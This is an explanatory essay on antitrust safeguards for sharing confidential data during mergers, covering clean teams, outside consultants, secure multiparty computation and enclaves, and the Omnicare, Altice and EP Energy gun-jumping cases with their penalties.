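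Omnicare also cited the merger agreement, which required UnitedHealth's approval for PacifiCare contracts above $3 million. Omnicare compared this requirement to the clauses in the Computer Associates and Gemstar cases. Pallmeyer replied that those settlements set no precedent and that such clauses are common in mergers. A side letter exempted Part D contracts from the requirement, and Omnicare argued that UnitedHealth would have given up its veto only if it already knew PacifiCare's prices. A UnitedHealth witness partly confirmed this, but testified that the company had reviewed the prices only at a very general level. Tinder thought a jury could draw Omnicare's inference from the letter, but could just as reasonably conclude that the exemption kept the two companies' negotiations separate.

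Some e-mails suggest that the data didn't reach Craig Stephens, who ran UnitedHealth's Part D contracting and could most easily have used them. When he received Omnicare's question in October, he asked a company lawyer whether they should assume that PacifiCare had no agreement with Omnicare. In January, three weeks after the merger closed, he asked his counterpart at PacifiCare whether it had one. Stephens would have had little need to ask if he had been part of the scheme, unless he wrote the e-mails to make himself look uninformed. Omnicare insisted that UnitedHealth had known about the contract for months.

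Another UnitedHealth executive, who did receive Frank's report, wrote at the time that "in year 2, we can move them to our contracts". This plan would have put PacifiCare's customers on the more expensive contract, the reverse of what Omnicare alleged.

Tinder described the exchange as "generalized and averaged high-level pricing data, policed by outside counsel". That phrase, from an appeals court, is very useful to a lawyer who wants to put employees on a clean team.

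### What the ruling leaves open

The judges were deciding whether a jury could find a conspiracy, not certifying the safeguards, and Pallmeyer found reason to doubt them. Jerry Knutson, a due diligence team member and the finance chief of UnitedHealth's business for older customers, testified that UnitedHealth had consulted employees outside the team about what it was learning because the team needed their help to interpret the information. Pallmeyer found a genuine dispute over whether people who made Part D decisions had received more than the confidentiality agreements allowed. She also wrote that UnitedHealth apparently "did not scrupulously enforce" the separation.

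She still ruled against Omnicare, partly because the information was so general and partly because a leak within UnitedHealth didn't prove an agreement with PacifiCare. Tinder mentioned the possible breach only briefly and did not discuss the clean team.

Gaps in the evidence also helped the insurers. The record didn't show who at PacifiCare had read the contents of Frank's envelope, and Pallmeyer reasoned that this gap was not evidence of a conspiracy. That is fair in a lawsuit, where Omnicare had to prove its case. But a company deciding whether to show a rival its prices would want the rival to prove that it would handle them properly, and would probably count it as a failure if nobody knew who had read the envelope's contents.

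The two judges disagreed about whether Frank was an outsider. Pallmeyer called him an outside actuary hired by UnitedHealth, while Tinder wrote that he worked for a UnitedHealth affiliate. Their opinions also differ on whether UnitedHealth's lawyers screened his report, since Pallmeyer noted that the record did not show whether they had seen it. Neither point could have saved Omnicare's claim. But if Tinder was right about Frank's employer, the appeals court accepted an arrangement in which an employee of the buyer's group read the rival's average bids. The arrangement was close to what supporters of an outsiders-only rule recommend if Pallmeyer was right.

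*Omnicare* is also weak evidence that a vetted employee like Alder's tax accountant can safely read customer contracts. Neither opinion lists the clean team's members or describes what they read in the clean room. The case is better evidence that a court will tolerate senior managers seeing averages. The people at the June meetings were mostly chief executives, finance chiefs and other senior managers. Pallmeyer was not surprised that some of them oversaw parts of the Part D business, and she treated seniority as a safeguard because senior people were less likely to work on the bids. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the FTC staff's advice or the Bosley case.

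Even the averages may have revealed more than the judges' descriptions suggest. In June PacifiCare disclosed an average discount of 16 per cent, the same discount as in the contract Omnicare signed in December. PacifiCare expected to sign up nearly 2,000 pharmacies and insisted on its own standard contract, so its average discount was probably close to what it would offer any one of them.

The biggest limitation is that the law required Omnicare to show that the two insurers had agreed on a common plan. If one UnitedHealth employee had remembered PacifiCare's 16 per cent and, without telling anyone, used it to bargain harder with a pharmacy, UnitedHealth would have been acting independently and the conspiracy claim would still have failed. Omnicare could have argued that the exchange of information was itself unlawful, but Tinder pointed out that its complaint hadn't made that claim, and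 added that the evidence wouldn't have supported it.

### The case for outsiders only

Even an honest employee can misuse data in this way. Suppose the merger fails, and six months later a salesman asks Alder's tax accountant over lunch whether Birch could afford to match a certain price. He may learn something even if she refuses to answer, and if she gives an opinion, she may sincerely believe it comes from general experience. The question could also come from the manager her next promotion depends on. An outside consultant is less likely to face such questions because she doesn't work alongside Alder's sales staff.

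Something similar happened at UnitedHealth. Before Stephens answered Omnicare's question in October, he consulted two of his superiors, who had both learned something about PacifiCare's plans during due diligence. Stephens testified that nobody he contacted had suggested what to write, and Tinder found no evidence that the reply drew on improper information. Both may well be right, but it would be hard to show that what the two superiors knew had no effect on the conversation. Even with millions of pages of documents and nearly sixty depositions, Omnicare couldn't establish what people had done with the data. If misuse is this hard to prove afterwards, that is a good argument for keeping the data away from employees.

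The French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence) stated this position strongly in its *Décision n° 16-D-24 du 8 novembre 2016*, when it fined the telecoms group Altice €80 million for taking control of two companies before their purchase was cleared. Paragraphs 260 to 262 set out how merging firms should handle strategic information.

Under paragraph 260, firms must set up a system that prevents any strategic information from passing between independent companies, whatever their reasons for wanting to share it. In paragraph 262's example, the firms' advisers can read and analyse the information, but no employee can, even one without an operational role. Outside organisations such as investment banks, auditors and economists can then present results that are aggregated or anonymised enough to reveal nothing strategic. Alder's accountant could not read the data under this arrangement,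 despite having nothing to do with sales.

Paragraph 261 is less strict. The authority writes there that firms don't have to use a third party, and that using one may not be enough to prevent every anticompetitive exchange. The outside advisers in paragraph 262 are only one of the "classic" solutions the authority has in mind. A firm therefore doesn't break a French rule merely by putting employees on its clean team. But it still has to satisfy paragraph 260, and whether it can depends on whether an employee reading the data counts as the company reading them.

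Altice's cable company, Numericable, had agreed with one of the targets that sensitive documents would go to two members of Numericable's legal department. In paragraph 318, the Autorité de la concurrence objected that French in-house lawyers work under management's authority and aren't subject to the professional secrecy rules that bind independent lawyers. It concluded that giving them the data was equivalent to giving it to the whole company. The target's legal manager had recommended sending such information only to independent third parties.

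In-house lawyers are among the employees least involved in sales, so the point about management's authority would seem to apply to nearly all staff. However, the competition authority didn't need this reasoning to reach its decision, because the companies hadn't followed the arrangement. Altice had also settled without contesting the charges, so it never challenged the reasoning in court.

The point about professional secrecy doesn't carry over easily to the United States either. In the Omnicare case, UnitedHealth used attorney-client privilege to keep one of its in-house lawyers from testifying about Stephens's e-mail. The French example also doesn't describe a general European rule, because the European Commission's guidelines accept clean teams of employees.

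Outsiders face pressure too. A consultant who hopes for more work from Alder next year has a reason to please Alder's managers, and outside lawyers also have lapses. If the worry is that managers can pressure the person who reads the data, a consulting firm that earns half its income from one client may be less able to resist than a tax accountant two years from retirement.

### Expertise, money and speed

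A company that relies on its own employees has to find people who understand the data but have no influence over how the company competes. A small firm may have nobody like that. Its best-informed candidate may be someone like Alder's purchasing manager, whom counsel has to refuse.

Frank's withdrawal worked like the job restrictions that Birch could impose on Alder's team, but UnitedHealth lost an actuary from its Part D work a month before bids were due. He also had to decide without knowing how sensitive PacifiCare's information would be.

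Outsiders' fees are a burden mostly for small deals. If Alder and Birch replaced the tax accountant with a third consultant for $60,000, the fee would use up a quarter of the $239,000 they hoped to save in the first year. The same fee would have been negligible for UnitedHealth, which was paying about $8.8 billion for PacifiCare.

Hiring outsiders may not stop the leaks, either. Knutson's team knew the insurance business, but according to him they still had to consult colleagues to understand what they were reading. Consultants would probably have had more questions. A consultant who asks a UnitedHealth manager whether a 16 per cent discount is realistic tells him PacifiCare's discount. She could instead ask what range of discounts insurers usually get, but then counsel should check the wording of each question, and the answers will be less useful.

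Checks like that take time, and merging firms are often in a hurry. Frank met PacifiCare on 2 July and wrote his summary the next day, "under some time pressure", so that the lawyers could edit it. He managed this partly because he already knew UnitedHealth's plans for Part D. An adviser new to the subject would have had to learn the rules of a programme that hadn't started, with four days left before the signing.

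### Whether role or employer predicts misuse

The two camps agree about most of the people a firm might put forward, but they disagree about anyone whose job would qualify them to read the data and whose employer would rule them out, or the reverse.

| Candidate for Alder's clean team | If role decides | If employer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing manager | Refuse | Refuse |
| Tax accountant | Admit | Refuse |
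| In-house lawyer who handles only employment disputes | Admit | Refuse |
| Outside consultant who also advises Alder on its prices | Refuse | Admit |
| Outside economist with no other work for Alder | Admit | Admit |

A rule based only on employer has a serious problem, because it would let the consultant who recommends Alder's prices read Birch's. A sensible outsiders-only rule must therefore also take roles into account and exclude advisers who help the firm compete. The remaining disagreement is about the accountant and the in-house lawyer.

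A person's role probably predicts deliberate misuse better than their employer does, because someone who wants to exploit a rival's price needs a chance to set a price or win a customer. The employer may matter more for careless misuse, because colleagues talk, managers ask questions, and people get promoted into jobs that counsel didn't consider when vetting them. The UnitedHealth leak doesn't help much to decide between the two views. Knutson was the finance chief of a business that competed with PacifiCare, so a strict rule of either kind would have kept him off the team.

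The choice should also depend on how likely the deal is to fail. The French authority warned that exchanging strategic information can have a lasting effect on how firms behave, particularly if the merger falls through. If a regulator is likely to block the merger and the data include current prices for named customers, paying for an outsider seems worth it. A vetted employee is probably good enough if the deal will almost certainly close and the data are averages like those in *Omnicare*.

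## The view that a computer should read the data instead

An outside economist who reads Birch's prices for Alder this year may advise another chemical supplier next year, and, like the tax accountant, she can't forget the caustic soda price. On a third view, nobody should read the raw data. The firms would agree on a question, a computer would work out the answer from both sets of records, and people would see only the answer. If nobody has read Birch's prices, nobody can disclose them by accident or use them in a later bid. Counsel would have no readers to vet, and nobody would have to stay out of a sales job if the deal failed.

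Having a program read the data would have helped in the Omnicare case, where the record didn't show who at PacifiCare had read the averages in Peter Frank's envelope. The program could have compared the two insurers' averages and reported only whether they were close, so the envelope wouldn't have been needed.

Most people who hold this view are cryptographers and computer scientists, and they write more about auctions, statistics and financial supervision than about mergers. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues argue in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* that an organisation should be able to "choose not to know" sensitive data, so that it doesn't have to take sole responsibility for keeping them secret. Bogetoft and Nielsen suggest in *Efficient and Confidential Reallocation of Contracts* (2012) using the same technology for negotiations and for benchmarking, in which companies compare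 their performance. *Conclave* (2019) comes closer to antitrust, suggesting that regulators could measure monopolies from companies' private revenue data.

### Computing an answer from hidden inputs

*Secure multiparty computation* is a cryptographic method that lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced it in 1982. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2014) describes the puzzle he started from, in which two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth.

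Suppose Alder and Birch want to know how many customers they share, but not which ones. Each firm replaces its customers' names with codes using a public rule, then scrambles the codes with a secret number of its own. Without the scrambling, Birch could apply the rule to the name of every dairy in the region and look for matches in Alder's list.

In a toy version, each firm has three customers. A public rule turns each customer's name into a number. Alder's secret is 3, so it raises each number to the power of 3, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. Birch does the same with its secret, 5. The result is the same whichever firm goes first, so a shared customer ends up with the same number on both lists.

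| Customer | Supplier | Public number | After Alder's step only | After Birch's step only | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill Dairy | Both | 2 | 8 | 9 | 16 |
| Port Brewery | Both | 13 | 12 | 4 | 18 |
| Marsh Laundry | Alder | 3 | 4 | – | 12 |
| Quay Bakery | Birch | 6 | – | 2 | 8 |

Alder shuffles its scrambled numbers (8, 12 and 4) and sends them to Birch. Birch applies its own step, shuffles the results and returns 16, 18 and 12. Birch also sends its own scrambled list (9, 4 and 2, shuffled), and Alder turns it into 16, 18 and 8. Both final lists contain 16 and 18, so the firms share two customers. Alder can't tell which two, because Birch shuffled the list before returning it. Alder then tells Birch the total.

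With numbers this small, either firm could find the other's secret by trying every possibility. Real systems use numbers too large for this to work. Each firm also sees how long the other's list is, so they may want to agree on a length and pad their lists to it with dummy entries.

*Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) describes how banks and financial investigators could use the same kind of calculation to find customers who appear on several lists. It explains that participants learn only what the output reveals about each other's inputs. In a merger, however, an exact output can sometimes reveal a rival's figures.

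### The Danish sugar-beet auction

Danish farmers used secure multiparty computation to trade sugar-beet contracts on 14 January 2008. Bogetoft and colleagues, who designed the system, believe this was the technique's first large-scale practical use.

Several thousand farmers held contracts to deliver beets to Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed them. The EU had cut its support for sugar, so contracts needed to move to the farms that could grow beets most profitably. A national auction could move them, but a farmer's bid reveals a lot about his finances and productivity. Danisco was renegotiating its contracts with the same farmers and could have used the bids against them. It couldn't stay out of the auction, because it administered the contracts and some of them served as collateral for farmers' debts to it. Hiring a consultancy as auctioneer would have been very expensive,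 and the two sides would still have had to agree on its security rules.

Instead, three organisations ran the auction together: Danisco, the growers' association DKS and the research project that the system's designers belonged to. A program on each farmer's computer split every number in his bid into shares, one for each organisation.

Suppose one farmer wants to buy 5 tonnes at a certain price. His program picks a random number, say 3, and adds it to the 5 once, twice and three times to get shares of 8, 11 and 14, one for each organisation. Another farmer wants 7 tonnes and his program picks 2, so his shares are 9, 11 and 13. Each organisation adds its two shares, which gives totals of 17, 22 and 27. These rise by 5 each time, so the number before 17 is 12, which is the farmers' combined demand, found without anyone having to see either farmer's figure. In the real system, the programs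 used remainders after division by a huge prime number, which made a single share look random.

The computers added up supply and demand at each of 4,000 possible prices, still in shares. They then compared the two totals at the middle price. If demand was higher, the right price was in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. They repeated this on the remaining half, and about 12 comparisons were enough to find the price at which supply and demand roughly matched.

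In all, 1,229 farmers took part, and about 25,000 tonnes of production rights changed hands. Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008) reports that three PCs processed some 2,400 bids and decrypted only the final price and the list of buyers and sellers. According to Bogetoft and colleagues, the system also revealed how much each farmer traded at that price, and could open a few borderline bids if supply and demand didn't match exactly. It did not show Danisco how much the farmers would have traded at other prices.

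The designers considered a cheaper scheme in which one party would strip the names from the bids and another would read them. They rejected it partly because even anonymous bids would show a monopolist how much farmers would grow at each price. A clean team that only masks customers' names has a similar weakness.

The auction is good evidence that parties with opposing interests can use the method for a real transaction, though the conditions were favourable. None of the three organisations seriously suspected that another would attack the system, and any two of them could have combined their shares to read the bids. The research project also did the work for free, so the auction is weak evidence of what a commercial version would cost. In a survey, about 80 per cent of the farmers who answered said that confidentiality mattered to them, but Bogetoft and colleagues admit that most would have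 had no idea what multiparty computation was.

A later case looks more like an exchange between competitors. *Deploying secure multi-party computation for financial data analysis* (Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson, 2011) describes a system that a consortium of technology companies used to pool their financial figures. But those companies wanted statistics about their industry, whereas a buyer wants to know about one particular firm.

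### Secure enclaves and attestation

*Conclave* reports that existing methods of multiparty computation scaled poorly with the amount of data, even with few parties, and that programming them required expertise most analysts lacked. Its own system is faster partly because it relies on whatever trust the parties already have in each other, but two firms bidding for the same customers may not want to rely on that trust.

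A *secure enclave*, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area of a computer meant to hide data even from the machine's operator. Inside it, an ordinary program can work on ordinary data at close to normal speed. *Attestation* is a signed statement from the hardware saying which program is running inside the enclave. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe the version made by the chip company AMD. They work for a company in this business, but they are frank about the limits. Alder and Birch could use such an enclave as follows:

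1. They agree on a program that calculates the savings from joint deliveries. Experts for both firms read the code and compute its fingerprint, a short string that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. A cloud provider loads the program into an enclave. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that the provider's own software can't obtain.
3. A separate processor on the chip takes the fingerprint of what the provider loaded. It puts the fingerprint in a report and signs the report with a key that derives from the chip's manufacture.
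4. Each firm checks that the signature traces back to AMD and that the fingerprint matches the one it computed. If both checks succeed, it sends its customer file, encrypted so that only the program in the enclave can open it.
5. The program sends both firms the result, and the provider shuts the enclave down.

The signature proves that a genuine AMD chip loaded this exact program, if nobody has stolen the signing key. It doesn't prove that the program is trustworthy. If a programmer hid a line that copies Birch's prices into the results, the chip would still sign the report, and only someone who read the code could catch it. The signature also doesn't prove that Birch's file is accurate or, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out, that the machine is somewhere safe from physical tampering.

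Bogetoft and colleagues objected to secure hardware for a different reason. The hardware holds all the data in readable form, which no component does in multiparty computation, and somebody has to install, administer and update it. Attestation partly answers this objection, because an administrator who changes the program also changes the fingerprint. But the firms then have to review each update, and they have to trust the chip's maker, which neither of them can inspect.

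### Physical attacks on enclaves

In 2025 researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the University of Birmingham broke into protected memory on Intel and AMD servers, using a device that cost less than 50 euros. The attacker needs brief access to the inside of the machine, as maintenance staff might have, and can do it without leaving a trace. The researchers say the flaw is in the hardware and can't easily be fixed. That October, a largely American group published TEE.fail, an attack that worked on the two companies' newest enclaves. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers said it also broke the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors.

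The chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are outside what its enclaves are designed to resist. Intel took the same position on two earlier attacks, although it acknowledged that they could expose the keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker could produce a valid-looking report for a machine that protects nothing. Intel advised customers to check how well the machines they rely on are physically protected.

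In August 2026, however, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) listed fixes for another attack that required physical access, even though AMD considered that attack out of scope too. Tom's Hardware also reports on a 2026 attack that required no physical access and let a malicious cloud provider read protected memory and forge attestation reports.

In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026), who works for a company that develops this technology, says he thinks it is unrealistic for now to wait for robust hardware fixes. He proposes that each organisation sign certificates for the machines it guards, so that users can check who controls the machine they are using. Intel already offers something similar for its own chips. The certificate shows who is responsible for a machine, but users still have to trust that organisation to guard it.

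So Alder shouldn't host the enclave in its own building, where its staff could open the machine. A cloud provider with no stake in the chemicals market would be safer, though the firms would depend on its technicians much as they would depend on outside consultants. This would still be an improvement, because a consultant can reveal a price by accident, while a technician would have to attack the machine on purpose. If careless leaks are the main danger with honest employees, an enclave removes most of that danger even with these flaws.

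### What people still have to decide

Someone still has to choose what to ask the computer, and a bad question can produce a harmful answer even if the calculation is encrypted. Alder could ask, for example, for the lowest price Birch charges any dairy. Using software probably isn't a legal defence either. According to a law firm's post on LexBlog, the Department of Justice has argued that an exchange through an intermediary can violate section 1, and that combining or anonymising the data doesn't rule out a violation. Lawyers therefore have to approve each question in advance and decide which results may leave the system, much as they already do when they clear a clean team's report.

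Firms may also lie about their data. Alder could submit a list containing Hill Dairy and 39 invented names. If the program reported an overlap of one, Alder would know that Birch supplied the dairy. This problem is manageable, because an auditor could certify each firm's list after seeing only that firm's records. But lying is more tempting in a merger than it was in the sugar-beet auction, because a seller that overstates its contract renewals may get a higher price for the business, whereas a farmer who overstated the amount he wanted might have had to buy it.

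Work that nobody can specify in advance is the hardest to hand over to a computer, because multiparty computation requires a function that the parties have already agreed on. The number of shared customers is easy to define, and the saving from joint deliveries is too, once the firms agree on how to plan the routes. The work of valuing a business is harder to specify. Suppose Alder's analyst notices that Birch's profit margin fell sharply last spring. Birch may have lost a customer, changed its accounting or given a large discount to keep a contract, and she would need different documents to check each explanation. She wouldn't have known to ask about any of them before she saw the margin. If every follow-up question needs new code and approval from both sides' lawyers, the deal may be over before she finds the answer.

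A language model running in an enclave could perhaps read the contracts and follow such a trail. But the firms wouldn't know in advance what its report would contain, so counsel would have to review it as closely as a consultant's. The model would probably also run on graphics processors, and TEE.fail reports breaking their attestation.

Companies already sell a simpler tool with a confusingly similar name, the *data clean room*. It is a cloud service in which companies combine and analyse data under rules that limit what each can see or take out. A newspaper and a grocery chain might use one to check whether an advertisement led subscribers to buy more. FTC staff wrote that most of these services don't protect privacy by default, in a warning that Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Questions Data Clean Room Privacy Promises* dates to 13 November 2024. The services often start by giving both companies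 full access to the data, and the companies have to set up each restriction themselves. Using one also creates another place from which data can leak.

The warning was about consumers' privacy rather than competition, and AdExchanger notes that it was a staff blog post, not an enforcement action. But its practical point also applies to Alder and Birch, because a badly configured system could show Alder's whole deal team the file it was supposed to hide.

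Even a well-designed system still requires paperwork. Estonian researchers later used multiparty computation to link tax and education records for a statistical study. The project still involved signing contracts and negotiating with the data protection agency, according to *Applying Secure Multi-party Computation in Practice*.

For now, the method seems best suited to narrow questions that come up before the firms know whether a merger is worth pursuing. If Alder and Birch learned that they shared only two customers, they might decide that joint deliveries would save too little to justify the deal, and nobody at Alder would need to open Birch's file.

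## Whether the rules hold when executives want the data

Vetted employees, outside consultants and encrypted calculations protect a rival's data only if executives on both sides don't interfere. Those executives usually outrank the people who enforce the safeguards, and they have just committed a lot of money to the deal. Antitrust agencies have described four acquisitions in which the buyer's executives or sales staff got the target's secrets too early. Altice had no clean team when it bought PT Portugal, and XCL and Verdun put no limits on how their staff used EP's data. OTL, which ran Virgin Mobile in France, agreed on a safeguard with its buyer and then bypassed it. At SFR, another French operator, lawyers vetted the material, but the safeguard was too weak to keep it from the people it was meant to exclude.

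### SFR: no copies, but the top executives were in the room

In April 2014 Altice, through its French cable company Numericable, won the contest to buy SFR from Vivendi. SFR ran a mobile network and, like Numericable, sold broadband to households. The two companies had to keep competing until the French competition authority cleared the merger on 30 October.

In July SFR's chief executive proposed to Altice's chairman that SFR's managers present every part of the business in nine Tuesday meetings. He later told investigators that the meetings were meant to introduce the management teams and explain SFR's organisation and broad strategy. At most two or three SFR directors attended for each subject, along with a small team from the buyer. SFR's legal department approved the slides, and SFR didn't leave copies behind.

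The Autorité de la concurrence found that, despite these precautions, the slides gave the broadband prices SFR planned to charge from November, its promotions up to December and the margin on each product. They also tracked sales and cancellations month by month from January 2013. The wholesale division's slides listed its 30 largest customers and the revenue from each, and the network division's listed its 20 main suppliers and what each had billed. One presentation covered SFR's bid in a public tender that was still open, for a fibre network in the Seine-et-Marne département, including the expected costs and returns. Vivendi published some of these measures, but only as yearly figures for the whole business.

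The audience was the most senior people at Altice and Numericable. A chief executive who has seen a competitor's November prices on a screen can use them without keeping a copy of the slide. The authority concluded that these executives had learned a great deal of strategic information, regardless of what happened to the copies. In a sense, it also counted the precautions against the companies, because they showed that both sides had recognised the risk. Soon after the clearance, the companies printed and bound the slides and gave them to Numericable's management.

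The timing makes the meetings harder to defend. Vivendi had accepted Altice's offer on 5 April and the two companies signed the final agreement on 20 June, so Altice no longer needed the data to set a price when the meetings began in late August. It wanted the data to prepare for running SFR. A clean team could have done much of that work and given the executives a report that left out the November prices.

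The executives also wrote to each other directly. In April, SFR told Altice and Numericable that the same design firm was working on new set-top boxes for both sides. Altice's chairman wanted a single box so that the companies could buy together and push down suppliers' prices. Numericable's chief executive replied that it wasn't clever to send such e-mails while the competition review was under way. The chairman answered that coordination was normal because Altice had a contractual right to approve SFR's investments, though the agreement did not say that. SFR's chief executive later testified that nothing came of the idea. But on 29 October, the day before clearance, Numericable's chief executive received SFR's complete plan for its Christmas promotions, including prices, expected extra sales and the effect on margins.

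The firms also had a genuine commercial contract to discuss. SFR was going to sell broadband over Numericable's cables under its own brand, much as a competitor, Bouygues Telecom, had done since 2009. The companies signed a confidentiality agreement for this project in March 2014 and settled most of the contract by the end of June. Vivendi, which still owned SFR and had the most reason to keep the businesses apart, didn't want to pay for the project before the sale closed, and it blocked SFR's order for set-top boxes. Managers on both sides worked around Vivendi by having Numericable order the boxes itself and delay SFR's bill for the preparatory work until after the closing. The authority estimated that the early start gained the merged company about six and a half months.

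### OTL: a safeguard that lasted less than a week

Numericable agreed to buy OTL in May 2014. OTL had no mobile network, so it rented capacity from larger operators such as Orange and resold it to customers. Numericable also rented capacity this way, so OTL's contracts would have shown it what a competitor was paying.

Under the purchase agreement, OTL needed Numericable's consent before it changed those contracts. If a request for consent contained sensitive information, OTL was supposed to send it only to Numericable's legal department. On 22 May, six days into the period the agreement covered, OTL's managing director e-mailed two draft contracts with Orange, including Orange's prices, to Numericable's chief executive and finance director. He also compared one of Orange's offers with SFR's, and argued that the future group would benefit because OTL would gain more than SFR lost. The chief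 executive agreed to the plan the same day.

OTL's legal manager advised its executives to pass sensitive terms through outside advisers on both sides. Numericable's adviser would read a proposed contract, decide whether it was sound business practice and recommend approval without revealing the terms. This would have kept Numericable's protection against a reckless contract without revealing Orange's prices to its executives. The Autorité de la concurrence found that the companies followed neither this advice nor their own agreement, which it considered inadequate anyway.

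From 22 September OTL also sent Altice and Numericable a weekly report on its sales, the average revenue from new customers, its forecasts and its coming promotions. OTL's managers used the same report every Monday to decide what to do next. It resembled the one Numericable sent to its parent company, Altice. The authority found nothing in the documents to show that Altice had used the report to steer OTL directly, but it still treated the access as part of an early takeover.

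The leak came from the seller's side. This is a problem for clean teams, which rely on the owner of the documents to sort them. The owner has the most reason to be careful before the firms sign. Afterwards, the target's managers may be thinking about their next employer. On 18 November, nine days before the authority cleared the purchase, Numericable announced that OTL's managing director would run consumer sales for the merged group, and he was already taking part in its projects. He may not have expected the job in May, but a manager in his position has little to gain by refusing the buyer's requests.

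Legal advice carried little weight in the announcement. SFR warned that the text had to make the appointment conditional on clearance, and Numericable's general secretary decided to put that condition in a six-point footnote. His counterpart at SFR asked whether insurance contracts did it this way.

According to the Autorité de la concurrence's announcement of the fine (2016), the first clues about the conduct came from competing operators in particular. Its investigators raided the offices of Numericable, SFR and OTL on 2 April 2015, about four months after both purchases were complete. They reconstructed the exchanges from computer files seized in the raids.

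### PT Portugal: no clean team at all

Altice signed an agreement to buy PT Portugal from the Brazilian operator Oi for €7.4 billion on 9 December 2014, five days after completing the purchase of OTL. Altice already owned two of PT Portugal's competitors, Cabovisão and ONI. According to the European Commission's *Case M.7993* (2018), Altice had studied PT Portugal for six weeks without a clean team or even an ordinary non-disclosure agreement.

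The companies knew what a clean team was, because PT Portugal had set one up for a separate project. On 17 April 2015, Altice asked that the employees on that project sign a letter reminding them of their duty of confidentiality, and attached a note on how to avoid gun-jumping. Four days earlier, the Commission had sent Altice its first questions about Altice executives' visits to PT Portugal.

Oi sent Altice nine formal requests for consent under the agreement before the merger was cleared. Altice and PT Portugal also had frequent calls, e-mails and meetings. PT Portugal asked for Altice's approval on a wide range of matters, some of which the agreement didn't cover, and supplied the information Altice needed to decide. It also sent detailed financial data and weekly performance figures unrelated to any request. The European Commission described the information as granular, recent and specific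 to PT Portugal, and found that Altice had become involved even in pricing.

The decision lists nine senior people at Altice who took part in these discussions or received information, including the chief executive, the finance chief and the head of strategy. Nothing limited what they could do with the information or whom they could tell. Altice still owned Cabovisão and ONI, which the Commission considered close competitors of PT Portugal. Altice had to promise to sell both, essentially its whole business in Portugal, before the Commission would approve the purchase.

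This came to light when the newspaper *Diário Económico* reported on 26 February 2015 that Altice was already at PT Portugal's offices to take control. When the Commission asked about the visits, Altice acknowledged three of them, in February and March. The Commission later demanded the complete mailboxes of several employees. The case might never have started if the executives had only talked by telephone, because a journalist could not have noticed the calls.

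The Commission fined Altice €124.5 million in April 2018, and the EU's courts reduced this to about €115 million over two appeals. The French authority announced its fine in November 2016, almost two years after Altice agreed to buy PT Portugal and too late to prevent the conduct the Commission punished. The two cases therefore provide little evidence about whether a company learns from being punished.

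### EP Energy: a salesman with access to the data room

The American oil producers Verdun and XCL were sister companies under common management. On 26 July 2021 they agreed to pay $1.445 billion for EP, which competed with XCL in Utah and with Verdun in Texas. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Equitable Relief* (2025) describes what followed, but the companies settled, so no court tested the allegations.

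On 28 July, two days after the signing, a Verdun sales and marketing employee contacted his counterpart at EP. He had seen the customer prices in EP's online data room for the sale, and he suggested changes to them. The EP employee kept consulting him while negotiating with customers and got his approval for the new contracts. Verdun also noticed that some of EP's contracts were priced below the market and told EP to raise those prices at the next opportunity, which it did.

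Clean teams exist to prevent this misuse. EP let a rival's salesman use the documents in the data room. According to the US Department of Justice, there were no adequate controls on access or use, so the salesman didn't have to bypass any.

Outside the data room, EP's chief operating officer sent a daily operations report to a group that included the chief executive and head of operations of both buyers. People responsible for sales and marketing received other daily reports showing EP's oil sales and deliveries by customer. XCL staff discussed EP's supplies directly with EP's customers, some of whom began to leave EP out of those discussions. EP made no meaningful attempt to resist the buyers' requests, and the buyers offered no protections of their own.

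The buyers had asked for control as well as information, making their bid conditional on the immediate right to approve EP's drilling. During the negotiations, XCL's executives wrote that they were "unable to move off this point". XCL then stopped EP's work on new wells for about three weeks, which contributed to shortages that autumn. EP also needed approval to spend more than $250,000, a low limit for an oil producer, and it asked for approval of smaller sums too.

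The complaint doesn't explain how officials discovered the conduct, but the firms' own files are a likely source, because the FTC was already investigating the merger and the complaint quotes many internal e-mails. The buyers let EP resume drilling around 17 August, once they realised that the FTC would investigate in full, but the information kept flowing for another ten weeks. Stopped wells are easy for an investigator to see, and the companies corrected that problem first.

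### What the fines cost

| Deal | Safeguard | How it failed | Source of the first clues | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFR | Lawyers vetted the slides and SFR kept the copies | Too weak: top executives watched the presentations | Competitors | €80 million, together with OTL |
| OTL | Only the buyer's legal department could receive sensitive documents | Bypassed: OTL sent contracts to the buyer's chiefs | Competitors | €80 million, together with SFR |
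| PT Portugal | None for the purchase | Absent | A newspaper | About €115 million after appeals |
| EP | A data room with no adequate limits on access or use | Absent | Not public; the FTC was reviewing the merger | $5.68 million |

The penalty in the EP case was about 0.4 per cent of the purchase price. Altice's European fine was about 1.6 per cent of what it paid for PT Portugal. The French fine was about 0.7 per cent of the group's 2015 French revenue, and the law allowed up to €552 million for each of the two purchases.

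The penalty in the EP settlement was $5,684,377, according to the Department of Justice, only $8,377 more than Gemstar and TV Guide paid in 2003. Adjusted for inflation, the newer penalty is much smaller. The Department had reduced it from the legal maximum, partly because the companies agreed to settle. Gibson Dunn reports that EP was responsible for half, which should in principle give a target a reason to guard its own data. But Verdun owned EP by then, so the same group presumably paid both halves.

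These fines don't show what the companies would have paid for the leak alone, because the agencies were also punishing early control. The American case rested on a single claim, that the buyers had in effect taken ownership of EP before the waiting period ended, and access to sensitive information is only one of several signs of ownership. The Commission fined Altice for carrying out a merger before notification and approval. The French authority thought each type of conduct might have been an offence by itself, but it set one fine for all of them. It took into account the size of the purchases, the length of the conduct and its deliberate nature, including attempts at concealment.

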